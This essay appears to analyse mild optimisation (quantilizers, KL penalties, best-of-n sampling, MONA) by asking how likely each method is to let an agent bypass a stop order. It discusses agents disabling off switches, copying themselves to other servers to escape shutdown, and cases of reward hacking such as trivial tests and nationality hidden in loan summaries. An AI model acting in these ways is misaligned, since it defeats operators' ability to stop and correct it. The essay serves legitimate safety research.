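In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

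Unlike neutrality, a rule of this kind can cover resource limits as well as shutdown, and it needn't stop a model from asking for more time. But the model has to recognise what counts as working around the rule. Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce this kind of aversion to resisting shutdown, since what counts as resistance depends on what people want, so he treats neutrality as a backup. The two also work together, because even a patchy aversion gives the agent some reason not to bypass a stop order, and a neutral agent won't act against that reason just to avoid shutdown.

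*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a mathematical version of such a ranking. The agent has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The task score can't exceed a fixed bound. Nayebi gives deference so much weight that the largest possible gain on truthfulness, impact and the task combined can't outweigh it. Without the bound, a valuable enough task could outweigh deference. In a simple one-step model, Nayebi proves that the agent's best policy is always to wait for human approval. If the agent learns the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the size of the errors. The hard part is then keeping those errors small in situations unlike the training data.

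### What is left for mild optimisation

A neutral agent still wants as much as it can get within a given length, so it could do as much harm as any other maximiser before someone stops it. It also has little reason to respect a spending cap, and will overspend if doing so produces more paperclips at every length. Enforcing the cap with a shutdown wouldn't deter it, because it ignores how its actions affect when it shuts down. Thornley mentions that similar gaps in preferences might be useful beyond shutdown, so designers could perhaps train agents to have preferences only between histories with equal budgets.

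Neutrality also doesn't rule out creating subagents. Replying to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a co-author grants that a neutral agent would create them if doing so benefited it at every trajectory length. The agent wouldn't benefit from hiding them, though, so people would probably notice.

A quantilizer would make unusual harms rarer, and it combines well with neutrality. In the earlier example with ten responses to a stop order, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would bypass the order 10% of the time. If it instead ranked the responses as a neutral agent would, with the tidiest way of obeying above every bypass, it would always obey, because that response makes up 9.5% of ordinary behaviour and would fill the whole top 5%. Lowering q would then no longer make a bypass more likely, although it could still increase other hidden harms. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable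 options combines less well with neutrality. Thornley's proof doesn't cover it, because it may choose an acceptable bypass even when it prefers to obey.

If an agent has a shutdown goal, it would be better to apply mild optimisation only to its second goal. A quantilizer rarely does anything unusual, so it might fail to use a new and dangerous ability to reach the button, which would defeat the purpose of the inner sandbox. Conitzer notes that designers can use any other safety technique on the second goal, and that methods for limiting side effects could help the AI shut down without doing anything else first.

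Making a model search less hard would probably help rules like Microsoft's the most, because the model would be less likely to find harmful actions that the rules fail to forbid.

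## Whether the quantilizer's guarantee survives long tasks and trained models

A quantilizer bypasses a stop order with probability at most r/q, where r is how often people bypass one and q is the fraction of ordinary actions it keeps. That limit covers a single choice from a known base distribution. Real agents make thousands of choices in a long task, and their developers usually train them instead of writing down the probabilities. Both facts can weaken the limit, in some cases so much that it no longer guarantees anything.

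### Small choices that multiply

Suppose an agent quantilizes every step of a task with q = 0.5, discarding only the worse half of what people do. Each action becomes at most twice as likely, but a sequence of 20 actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

Starting a copy on another server might take 20 steps, such as opening a terminal, logging in to a second machine and copying a folder. If people take each step half the time, they take all 20 about once in a million tries. If each step also scores in the better half of the options, a quantilizer that picks from that half at every step takes all 20 every time.

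The risks multiply like this only when a bypass results from steps that look ordinary. If people's chance of a bypass is at most r at every step, whatever has happened before, the risks add up instead. With r at one in a million and q = 0.5, the chance of a bypass over 20 steps is at most one in 25,000. But an agent can steer itself into situations that people rarely reach, where a bypass may be much more common.

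Present agents work on tasks far longer than 20 steps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the evaluation organisation METR. The best public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and the length of task they can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. At one decision a minute, 27 hours is 1,620 decisions. An agent that discarded only the worst 1% of actions at each decision could make some sequences about 12 million times as likely as they would be under imitation. To keep that factor to 100, it could discard only the worst 0.3%, which is barely different from imitation.

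The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time-horizon estimates and found that the doubling time was robust, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 would still leave a factor of about 1,200.

### Choosing a whole policy once

The usual way to keep the guarantee on long tasks is to quantilize once per task. The agent ranks whole policies by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Each policy already specifies what to do if a stop order arrives. If a fraction r of ordinary policies bypass the order, the agent therefore bypasses it with probability at most r/q, however many steps the task has.

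This works in theory, but nobody can list and rank every policy for a 27-hour task. One shortcut is to imitate what people did in complete runs that scored well. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for testing such methods, Kolb points out that this goes wrong when outcomes depend partly on luck. The agent can choose its actions but not its luck, so copying the successful runs may lead it to seek or avoid risks, depending on the situation.

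A stop order is bad luck for an agent trying to reach a target score. Suppose 10% of ordinary runs reach the target, and the agent acts as people do in those runs. When an order arrives, 99.9% of people obey it and miss the target, while 0.1% bypass it and reach the target. Every successful run that contains a stop order also contains a bypass, so the agent bypasses every order. An agent that picked a whole policy from the top 10% would bypass at most 1% of orders, ten times the human rate.

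Kolb notes that Taylor's original proposal avoids this by ranking policies by expected score, but thinks that approach looks infeasible when an agent must choose its actions one at a time.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that an agent can act one step at a time and still keep a guarantee for the whole task. An MDP, or Markov decision process, models a world with a fixed set of states and actions, in which the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action.

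Kosoy assumes that hidden penalties have the same form as rewards. Each state carries an unknown penalty of zero or more, which the agent incurs for the time it spends there, and later time counts for less. The designers know only that the penalties average at most 1 under a reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour.

As with Taylor's single choice, the worst case puts the whole penalty where the agent departs most from people, which here means the state where its share of time has grown by the largest factor. The expected penalty then equals that factor. The quantilal policy is the one that maximises

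average reward − η × (largest factor by which time in any state has increased)

where η sets how heavily hidden costs count.

Suppose people spend 50% of their time idle (reward 0), 49.9% working (reward 5) and 0.1% working with the off switch disabled (reward 10), and the agent can divide its time as it likes. By doubling the time spent in both working states, the agent stops being idle and raises its average reward from about 2.5 to 5. Increasing the factor beyond 2 adds only 0.005 per unit, because the agent can then gain only by moving time from ordinary work to work with the switch disabled. For any η between 0.005 and 2.5, it therefore stops at a factor of 2 and has the switch disabled 0.2% of the time, whereas an ordinary maximiser would have it disabled all the time.

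Kosoy proved that when the weight on later time shrinks by a constant factor at each step, an agent can follow a quantilal policy by looking only at its current state, though it may have to randomise. A computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In this sense, quantilizing over a long task is not fundamentally harder than maximising over it.

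How well this protects a stop constraint depends on what the states record. A state can record directly whether the off switch is disabled. Overspending is harder to capture because it depends on the total of all purchases, so designers would have to include the running total in the state. Every such addition multiplies the number of states, and an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is little use when there are more states than any computer could store. The agent must also know the probabilities that govern its world, and Kosoy postponed the case where it has to learn them.

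### One in ten thousand, ten thousand times

Risks still add up across tasks when the quantilizer chooses one policy per task. If the limit is one bypass in 10,000 stop orders, 10,000 orders could lead to one bypass on average, with a 63% chance of at least one if the orders are independent. A company whose agents received a million stop orders a day could expect up to 100 bypasses daily.

Picking a single policy for all 10,000 orders wouldn't lower the average. If a few people always bypass orders and everyone else always obeys, the agent would have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of picking a policy that bypasses every order.

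To cut the expected number of failures over 10,000 orders to 0.01, designers would need to limit the probability of failure to one in a million per order. At q = 0.01, r would have to be one in 100 million, which is far too low to confirm by watching people respond to stop orders.

Any safeguard that sometimes fails has this problem, and risks that add up grow far more slowly than risks that multiply. Whether the total is acceptable depends mostly on whether people can undo a bypass. A hundred jobs that overrun their compute limits cost money, but even one copy of a model that keeps running where nobody can find it may be unacceptable.

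### Is a quantilizer only a maximiser with fewer bits?

Some critics argue that quantilizers are less new than they look, because a quantilizer does about as well as a maximiser that can choose only log₂(1/q) bits of its plan. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a q of 0.01 corresponds to about 6.6 bits and a q of one in a million to about 20.

Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs. A given n-bit program turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer with q a little below 2⁻ⁿ should do at least as well as the best program of that length. Conversely, a maximiser limited to about n bits of output could number a series of random draws and name the first one in the top 2⁻ⁿ. That draw's number will usually be around 2ⁿ, which takes about n bits to write down. The quantilizer and this maximiser therefore score about equally well, give or take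 a constant number of bits. The critics add that safety researchers had already found limits on an AI's output unsatisfactory as a safeguard.

A good objection to quantilizing over random behaviour is that nearly all random motor commands leave a robot twitching on the floor. This means q would have to be tiny for the robot to do anything useful, and the plans left at that q could include very dangerous ones.

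The objection is much weaker when people supply the base distribution. If people steering the robot with a joystick make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 adds two bits of selection to an already fairly competent performance. Two agents that score equally well can also differ in safety. A maximiser might need only ten bits to specify "disable the off switch", but if people do that once in a billion times, a quantilizer needs about 30 bits of selection to do so reliably.

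Bits are still a convenient measure of protection. Protection against a one-in-a-million bypass starts at about 20 bits. A single choice at q = 0.01 removes 6.6 bits and leaves 13.3, which is the familiar limit of one in 10,000. Twenty choices at q = 0.5 remove all 20.

### Best-of-n sampling keeps the limit

Developers of language models already use something close to quantilizing. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from a model and keep the one that scores highest. No output becomes more than n times as likely as before, and the proof is short:

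1. The method can only return an output that appears among the n draws.
2. Each draw is output y with probability D(y).
3. The chance that at least one of n draws is y is at most n × D(y), because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

The same steps work for any group of outputs. If the model bypasses a stop order with probability r, best-of-n does so with probability at most n × r, which is the quantilizer's limit with q = 1/n. In the earlier example, where people bypass 0.5% of orders and every bypass outscores obeying, best-of-10 would bypass 4.9% of orders, against 5% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. For this limit to hold, each draw must be a whole response to the order, because applying best-of-n at every step multiplies the risks, just as quantilizing every step does.

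A large n removes the protection, as a small q does. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which a large n makes results worse, because more draws turn up more responses that are rare under the original model and that the scoring model overrates. A softer version picks one of the n draws at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) found that this can reduce the damage when the scoring model is poor. The limit of n still applies, because the softer version can also return only a response it has drawn.

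### KL penalties do not

Developers also train models to score well, and often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually β times the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, weighted by how often the new model produces it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the best policy under this penalty, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula. The new probability of output y is proportional to

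D(y) × exp(score(y)/β)

A higher score therefore keeps making an output more likely, whereas a quantilizer's limit doesn't depend on the score. Suppose the original model bypasses one order in a million, every way of obeying scores 6 and every bypass scores 9.5. With β = 0.5, the trained model bypasses about 0.1% of orders. Halving β to 0.25 raises that to 55%, as does keeping β at 0.5 and doubling the bypass's advantage from 3.5 points to 7. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would bypass at most one order in 10,000 in all three cases.

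Developers can restore a limit by keeping scores within a fixed range, but that limit is often weak. If scores run from 0 to 1, no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1 and 485 million times for β = 0.05.

A fixed budget of KL divergence doesn't help much either. The table shows how far the bypass rate of a model that bypasses one order in a million could rise within a given budget. It compares this with a quantilizer that has the same divergence from the model, which is ln(1/q). Divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

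| KL divergence | Highest bypass rate within the budget | Highest bypass rate for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 1 in 370,000 |
| 5 nats | 41% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 10 nats | 76% | 1 in 45 |

The difference arises because KL divergence is an average. An agent can stay within a KL limit while making one rare action much more likely, if it leaves everything else nearly unchanged. Making a one-in-a-million action certain takes only 13.8 nats. A limit of 10 nats guarantees a bypass rate of at most 1% only if the original rate is no more than about 1 in 10⁴³⁷. For a quantilizer with the same divergence, an original rate of about 1 in 2.2 million is low enough.

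These figures are worst cases, and a trained model reaches them only if bypasses score well and training finds those bypasses. The two approaches can be close in practice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the output of soft best-of-n approaches the KL-penalised optimum as n grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The limit of n still holds at any given n, so stopping at a modest n gives some protection that the optimum lacks.

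### When the base is only a guess about people

So far we have assumed that the base distribution is exact. A trained imitator only estimates what people would do, and it has to guess in situations its training data didn't cover. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can exploit those guesses.

The argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave and gives simpler theories more weight. Each theory has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until some new event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward as hard as they can. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. The twin's description is slightly longer, by Δ bits, so the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times as much weight as the original theory. An agent under a KL budget can therefore wait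 for the event and then switch to reward-seeking, which uses about Δ bits of the budget only once.

More training data barely helps. Extra data makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The first stop order from a new monitoring system might be such an event.

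The same guesses would raise a quantilizer's r. If Δ is 20, the imitator might give a bypass a probability of about one in a million in the new situation, even if no person would attempt one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would still bypass at most one order in 10,000, but a KL budget of 20 bits, or about 14 nats, would let the agent bypass every order. So Cohen and colleagues' result is a stronger objection to KL penalties than to quantilizers, provided the quantilizer makes one choice for the whole task.

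Another experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its KL budget covered the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a middling 0.5. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget trying to do the same and partly succeeded. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time and to the 10-nat one 85% of the time.

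Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget did not weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, because the agent used budget once to switch to silence and then needed almost none to stay silent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a task rather than the divergence per token (a word or part of a word). This matters more as tasks get longer.

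The models in this experiment are old and weak by present standards, and staying silent is very different from disabling an off switch. Cohen and colleagues also say the experiment didn't test their claim that the highest-scoring behaviour tends to be simple. It does show a trained agent habitually doing something to which the imitator gave only a small remaining probability.

### Asking for help and testing the limit

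Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible theories about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true theory is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than people are. A quantilizer built on it would then regain the r/q limit with people's real r. The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody had a practical way to build this imitator in 2024. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to substitute a group of ordinary models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

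A more recent approach, from *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), measures the risk instead. It starts with a safe policy and an optimised one, caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at b times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The rescaling can undo much of the cut. Suppose the safe policy bypasses one order in a million, the optimised policy bypasses 99%, and b is 100. The cut reduces the probability of bypassing an order to one in 10,000 and leaves the probability of obeying at 1%. After rescaling, the agent bypasses about 1% of orders, nearly 10,000 times the safe policy's rate.

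Prinster and colleagues therefore check each value of b against data from the safe policy. They reweight the data to estimate how often the combined policy would break a rule, try increasing values of b, and stop before the estimate exceeds the risk the user will accept. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences of the kind that biologists optimise. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules without this method, but the rate stayed near the chosen level with it. A moderate limit also slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

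The guarantee is an average over situations, and it can fail if the situations change. It also works better for common failures than for rare ones, because the estimate always allows for the next case being a failure. Certifying a bypass rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes at least about 10,000 recorded responses to stop orders, and more if the new policy differs much from the safe one.

### Where a safe base could come from

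All of this assumes a safe distribution to start from, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone knows where to get one. Kolb suggests a language model trained only to predict text. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of ordinary behaviour, but its predictions depend on the prompt. It may predict that work stops when the prompt is an office memo, but that the machine locks the door when the prompt is a science-fiction story, so its r varies with the kind of situation.

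A model already trained to finish tasks is a riskier base, because that training may have made bypasses more common before the quantilizer chooses anything. The r/q limit covers only the quantilizer's later selection.

People aren't always safe either, since someone with a deadline may ignore an order they would normally obey. Suppose people bypass one order in 10,000 when calm and one in 100 under pressure, and 1% of orders arrive under pressure. Their overall rate is about one in 5,000, so at q = 0.01 the guarantee caps the agent's overall bypass rate at about 2%. But for orders that arrive under pressure the cap is 100%, so the agent may bypass all of them. Those could easily be the orders that matter most, because an operator is more likely to halt a job in a hurry when something has gone wrong.

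Some orders have no human precedent. No person has had to decide whether to let an operator delete the only copy of themselves, for example, so an imitator would have to invent the human response. Designers could narrow the gap with drills in which people work through an agent's tasks under realistic deadlines and receive stop orders at awkward moments. The drills would give designers an r for the situations they rehearsed. For the rest, the pessimistic imitator's rule of asking for help seems the best default.

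## How much capability mild optimisation costs

Even with a safe base distribution, a quantilizer loses some performance because it usually doesn't choose the highest-scoring action. The loss depends on how much ordinary attempts vary and how often they succeed.

### What a tenfold rise in risk buys

Suppose the scores of ordinary attempts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The table shows how far above the ordinary average a quantilizer scores, in standard deviations. (About two thirds of attempts fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

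| Attempts kept | Average score | Gain over the row above | Largest rise in bypass risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0 | | None |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | 0.91 | 100 times |
| Best 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.70 | 1,000 times |

If ordinary work earns 60 marks on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the three quantilizers average about 78, 87 and 94. Each tenfold rise in risk adds fewer marks than the one before.

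The best q therefore depends on how much harm a bypass does. Suppose people bypass one order in a million (r = 0.000001) and every bypass scores higher than obeying, so that the bypass rate is exactly r/q. Lowering q improves the expected outcome as long as the worst action still in the pool scores less than the pool's average minus the expected harm. So q = 0.01 is best if one bypass does as much harm as losing about 3,400 standard deviations of performance, and q = 0.1 is best if it does as much harm as losing 47,000. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers average performance by 0.91 standard deviations per task.

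In some kinds of work, a few attempts are far better than the rest. In one standard model (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), the best 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts average about 3, 10 and 32 times the mean score for all attempts. Research ideas may fit this pattern better than exam marks do, in which case a developer would have much more to gain from a low q.

### Tasks that succeed or fail

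Many tasks have only two outcomes, such as a program passing or failing its tests. Suppose ordinary attempts succeed with probability p. A quantilizer with q above p keeps every successful attempt and fills the rest of its pool with failures, so it succeeds with probability p/q. For near-certain success, q has to be at or below p.

As q falls to p, the chance of success and the upper limit on risk rise in proportion. With p at 1% and r at one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds 10% of the time and bypasses at most one order in 100,000. At q = 0.01 it always succeeds and bypasses at most one in 10,000. Either way, there is at most one bypass for every 10,000 successes, which is the average rate for people who keep making ordinary attempts until one works.

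Once q is below p, every attempt in the pool is a success, so they all tie. If the agent breaks ties in proportion to the base probabilities, lowering q further changes nothing. Its bypass rate equals the share of successful ordinary attempts that include a bypass. That share can't be more than r/p, which gives these limits when r is one in a million:

| Ordinary attempts that succeed | q needed for near-certain success | Highest possible bypass rate |
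|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 100% |

Easy tasks can therefore be protected with little loss of capability, while a task that hardly anyone has managed may get no protection at all. The last row shows the worst case, and possibly none of the rare successes involves a bypass. Checking this is hard when successes are rare. Finding no bypass in about 300 successes would give 95% confidence that at most 1% of successes involve one. Collecting that many takes about 600 attempts if half succeed and three million if one in 10,000 does, and there are no successes to inspect if nobody has ever managed the task.

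A low q also requires a lot of compute. If the agent finds good actions by sampling, it needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so 1,000 samples give about ten bits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably get more capability by using the compute to train a bigger model for longer. A reader of the post suggests that developers could avoid much of this computation by training a second model on the selected outputs.

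### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on what he called robust reward problems. Such a problem has four parts: the available actions, the explicit reward designers write down, the possible implicit rewards they leave out, and human demonstrations. True performance is the explicit reward plus the implicit one. The implicit reward must average at least −k over the demonstrations, so a teacher who leaves a requirement unstated has to demonstrate it.

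Quantilizers have the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. Suppose instead that hidden losses cannot exceed c, but hidden benefits can be any size. Every action a quantilizer keeps could then have a hidden loss of c, as long as the discarded actions had hidden benefits large enough to keep the demonstrators' average above −k. The quantilizer therefore guarantees only its average score minus c, while a maximiser guarantees the best score minus c and imitation guarantees the ordinary average minus k. In the earlier example with ten responses to a stop order, and with k = 0.1, imitation guarantees 4.2 and maximising guarantees 9.5 − c, so maximising is the better choice if c is below 5.3.

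If hidden losses are unlimited too, only imitation has any guarantee. An agent that doesn't imitate people exactly takes some actions more often than they do and others less often. An action it takes more often could carry a huge loss that was offset in the demonstrations by the benefit of an action it takes less often.

Carey adapted three simulated environments so that the score the agent received differed from the true goal:

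| Environment | True goal | Score the agent received | Human runs | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Get a car from a valley to a finish line quickly | How far right the car was | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Keep a hopping robot upright and moving forwards | How far it leaned forwards | 3,835 | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points | 380 | Trapped the ball there |

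For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by the agent's score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the score.

The quantilizers achieved the true goal better than the maximisers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with a higher q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only environment where the theory gave any quantilizer a guarantee.

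Hopper may have suited quantilizers because the human runs with more forward lean also tended to be better. It also had the most data. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer has about 38 runs to learn from in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on four games of pinball may play badly just from lack of data.

The paper is inconsistent on some details. Its methods section says q ranges from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the one clear win over imitation lies outside the stated range. The two people who produced the Hopper runs contributed 1,462 and 2,273, which add up to 3,735, not 3,835. The results therefore support quantilizing over maximising a bad score, but only weakly over imitation.

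Other researchers have since used the same recipe under different names, mainly to see how well it performs. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tested "percentile behaviour cloning", which imitates the best 10%, 25%, 40% or 100% of the data. The paper's own method, which learns from all the data and takes a target score as an input, beat every version of percentile cloning in most games. Poor runs can still teach a model something when data is scarce. The paper adds that the only way to find the best percentage is to try each one in the environment. That would be a dangerous way to choose q for an agent that might bypass stop orders. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) includes a version that keeps the top 10% of runs, or only the successful ones if a task can only succeed or fail. Neither study gave the agent a deliberately wrong score, as Carey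 did, so they provide evidence about the recipe's performance but not its safety.

### When optimising less costs nothing

Carey's maximisers did worse than agents that optimised less strongly, because they optimised the wrong score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the same effect in best-of-n sampling, where drawing more outputs makes the winning output's score more likely to be too high.

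"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples, n, grows. If it rises and then falls, every sample beyond the peak lowers quality and raises the upper bound on bypass risk, so stopping at the peak sacrifices no quality. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from examples for which both the score and the true quality are known.

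Such examples may not exist for the tasks that matter most. Developers would then not know in advance when to stop optimising, a problem that *Take Goodhart Seriously* raises. Even if they measured the peak in average quality correctly, they would learn little about whether the system obeys stop orders, because a bypass that occurs once in 10,000 tasks barely changes the average. They could stop optimising exactly at the peak and still have raised the bypass rate a hundredfold.

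Cautious optimisation gives up a measurable amount of reward when designers don't know where the true reward peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested, in small simulated worlds, a rule that requires only a limit on how far the score can differ from the true reward. The rule stops optimising as soon as further progress could lower any true reward within that limit. It prevented a decline in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was this large because most of the possible true rewards would still have risen after the stopping point. It was smaller when the score was close to the true reward.

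### Google DeepMind's judgement

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for making advanced AI safe, Shah, Irpan and colleagues consider satisficers and quantilizers and don't expect either to be worth the loss in performance. They accept the intuition that an agent usually has to search harder to find an exploit than to find the intended behaviour. But they object that limiting the search "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities", which significantly reduces performance.

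They don't measure how much capability mild optimisation loses, and they note that most methods for limiting optimisation are untested in frontier systems. The loss also depends heavily on whether the limit applies uniformly to every task. On a task that ordinary attempts complete half the time, a quantilizer loses nothing by stopping at q = 0.5. A designer could also let an agent optimise hard when it tunes a database query and mildly when it has access to money or servers, although this requires knowing which decisions are risky.

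The objection is stronger for the systems the plan covers, which at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work. The plan also treats even more capable AI as a serious possibility. In theory, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that drew on skilled adults' work would reach the 99th percentile, but with up to 100 times the bypass risk. Performing much better would require a q so low that the guarantee would offer little protection.

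### Planning less far ahead

Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training makes an agent plan. The main example is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the outcome.

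MONA would remove one reason for an agent to prepare a way around stop orders. Suppose an agent copies itself to another server early in a task so that a later stop order won't matter. Ordinary training would reward the copying if it led to a finished task. Under MONA, the agent would gain from copying itself only if the overseer thought it was a sensible step. But MONA offers no protection if a single command both disables the off switch and earns a high immediate reward.

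Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared it with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. The MONA model earned less of the reward used in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.
- **Deciding on loans.** A model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries and scored higher than it could have done honestly. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality.
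- **Pushing boxes.** An agent had to push one box into a hole in front of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two.

In the loan setting, the MONA model lost only the extra score available from breaking the rule. In the code setting, the MONA model did the intended job better, so there was no real loss.

In the box-pushing experiments, when the overseer's judgements were less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the job well, which made it more likely to block the camera. Heath (2026) re-examined this setting in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data released with the original study, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while an agent with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with trained models. The best of the resulting agents never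 cheated either, but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so its result isn't a fair estimate of how much an imperfect overseer reduces performance.

The approval also must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan, the hidden use of nationality returned.

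MONA may reduce capability most by keeping agents from learning good ideas that no overseer recognises. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder but that proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would struggle to learn such a move, since nobody would have approved of it beforehand. In early 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, whose potential for harm they considered limited, but they thought more capable systems might need it.

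### Tasks that need only modest gains

One defence of quantilizers is that much useful work doesn't require exceptional actions. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizers are meant for cases where the base distribution is safe and the agent can succeed without selecting very hard. Bookkeeping, routine programming and translation seem to fit. If ordinary attempts succeed half the time, a quantilizer can succeed nearly every time while at most doubling the bypass risk.

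This defence gets stronger as base models improve. In tests that METR reported in November 2026, the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. With such a model as the base, a q of about 0.5 would be enough even for those tasks. But r would then be the model's own bypass rate, which may be much higher than a person's.

Curing a disease is different, because success is extremely rare in the base distribution. But an unprecedented project may still consist of ordinary steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps, people complete each one correctly 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the project. About one ordinary attempt in 38,000 succeeds. If people bypass a stop order in one of every million steps, about one project in 10,000 includes a bypass. Choosing a whole plan at once with q = 1/38,000 would guarantee nothing, because the upper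 bound on the probability of a bypass would be above 100%.

If the agent instead quantilizes each step with q = 0.9, it can get every step right, and its chance of a bypass over the whole project is at most about one in 9,000, which is close to the ordinary rate. This requires that the agent can tell whether each step has worked before it starts the next. The one-in-a-million rate must also apply at every step, whatever came before, because otherwise the risks could multiply.

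Shah and colleagues make a related case for giving AI systems well-defined tasks and fixed resources. They argue that this "doesn't leave too much value on the table", because even work such as inventing cures needs deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. Dividing projects into such tasks would also reduce the capability lost by quantilizing, which weakens their own objection to quantilizers.

### Pressure to lower q

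A small loss in performance can put a developer at a large disadvantage against competitors. Suppose two companies offer the same service, one using q = 0.01 and the other q = 0.001, and customers choose whichever result scores higher. If scores are normally distributed, the second company's results are only 0.7 standard deviations better on average. But the second company wins 95% of comparisons, however the scores are distributed, because 90% of the first company's results fall outside the top 0.1% and always lose, while the remaining 10% win half the time.

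The first company then has a strong reason to lower its own q to 0.001. If it does, each company wins half the time, as when both used 0.01, but the upper bound on bypass risk is ten times higher for both.

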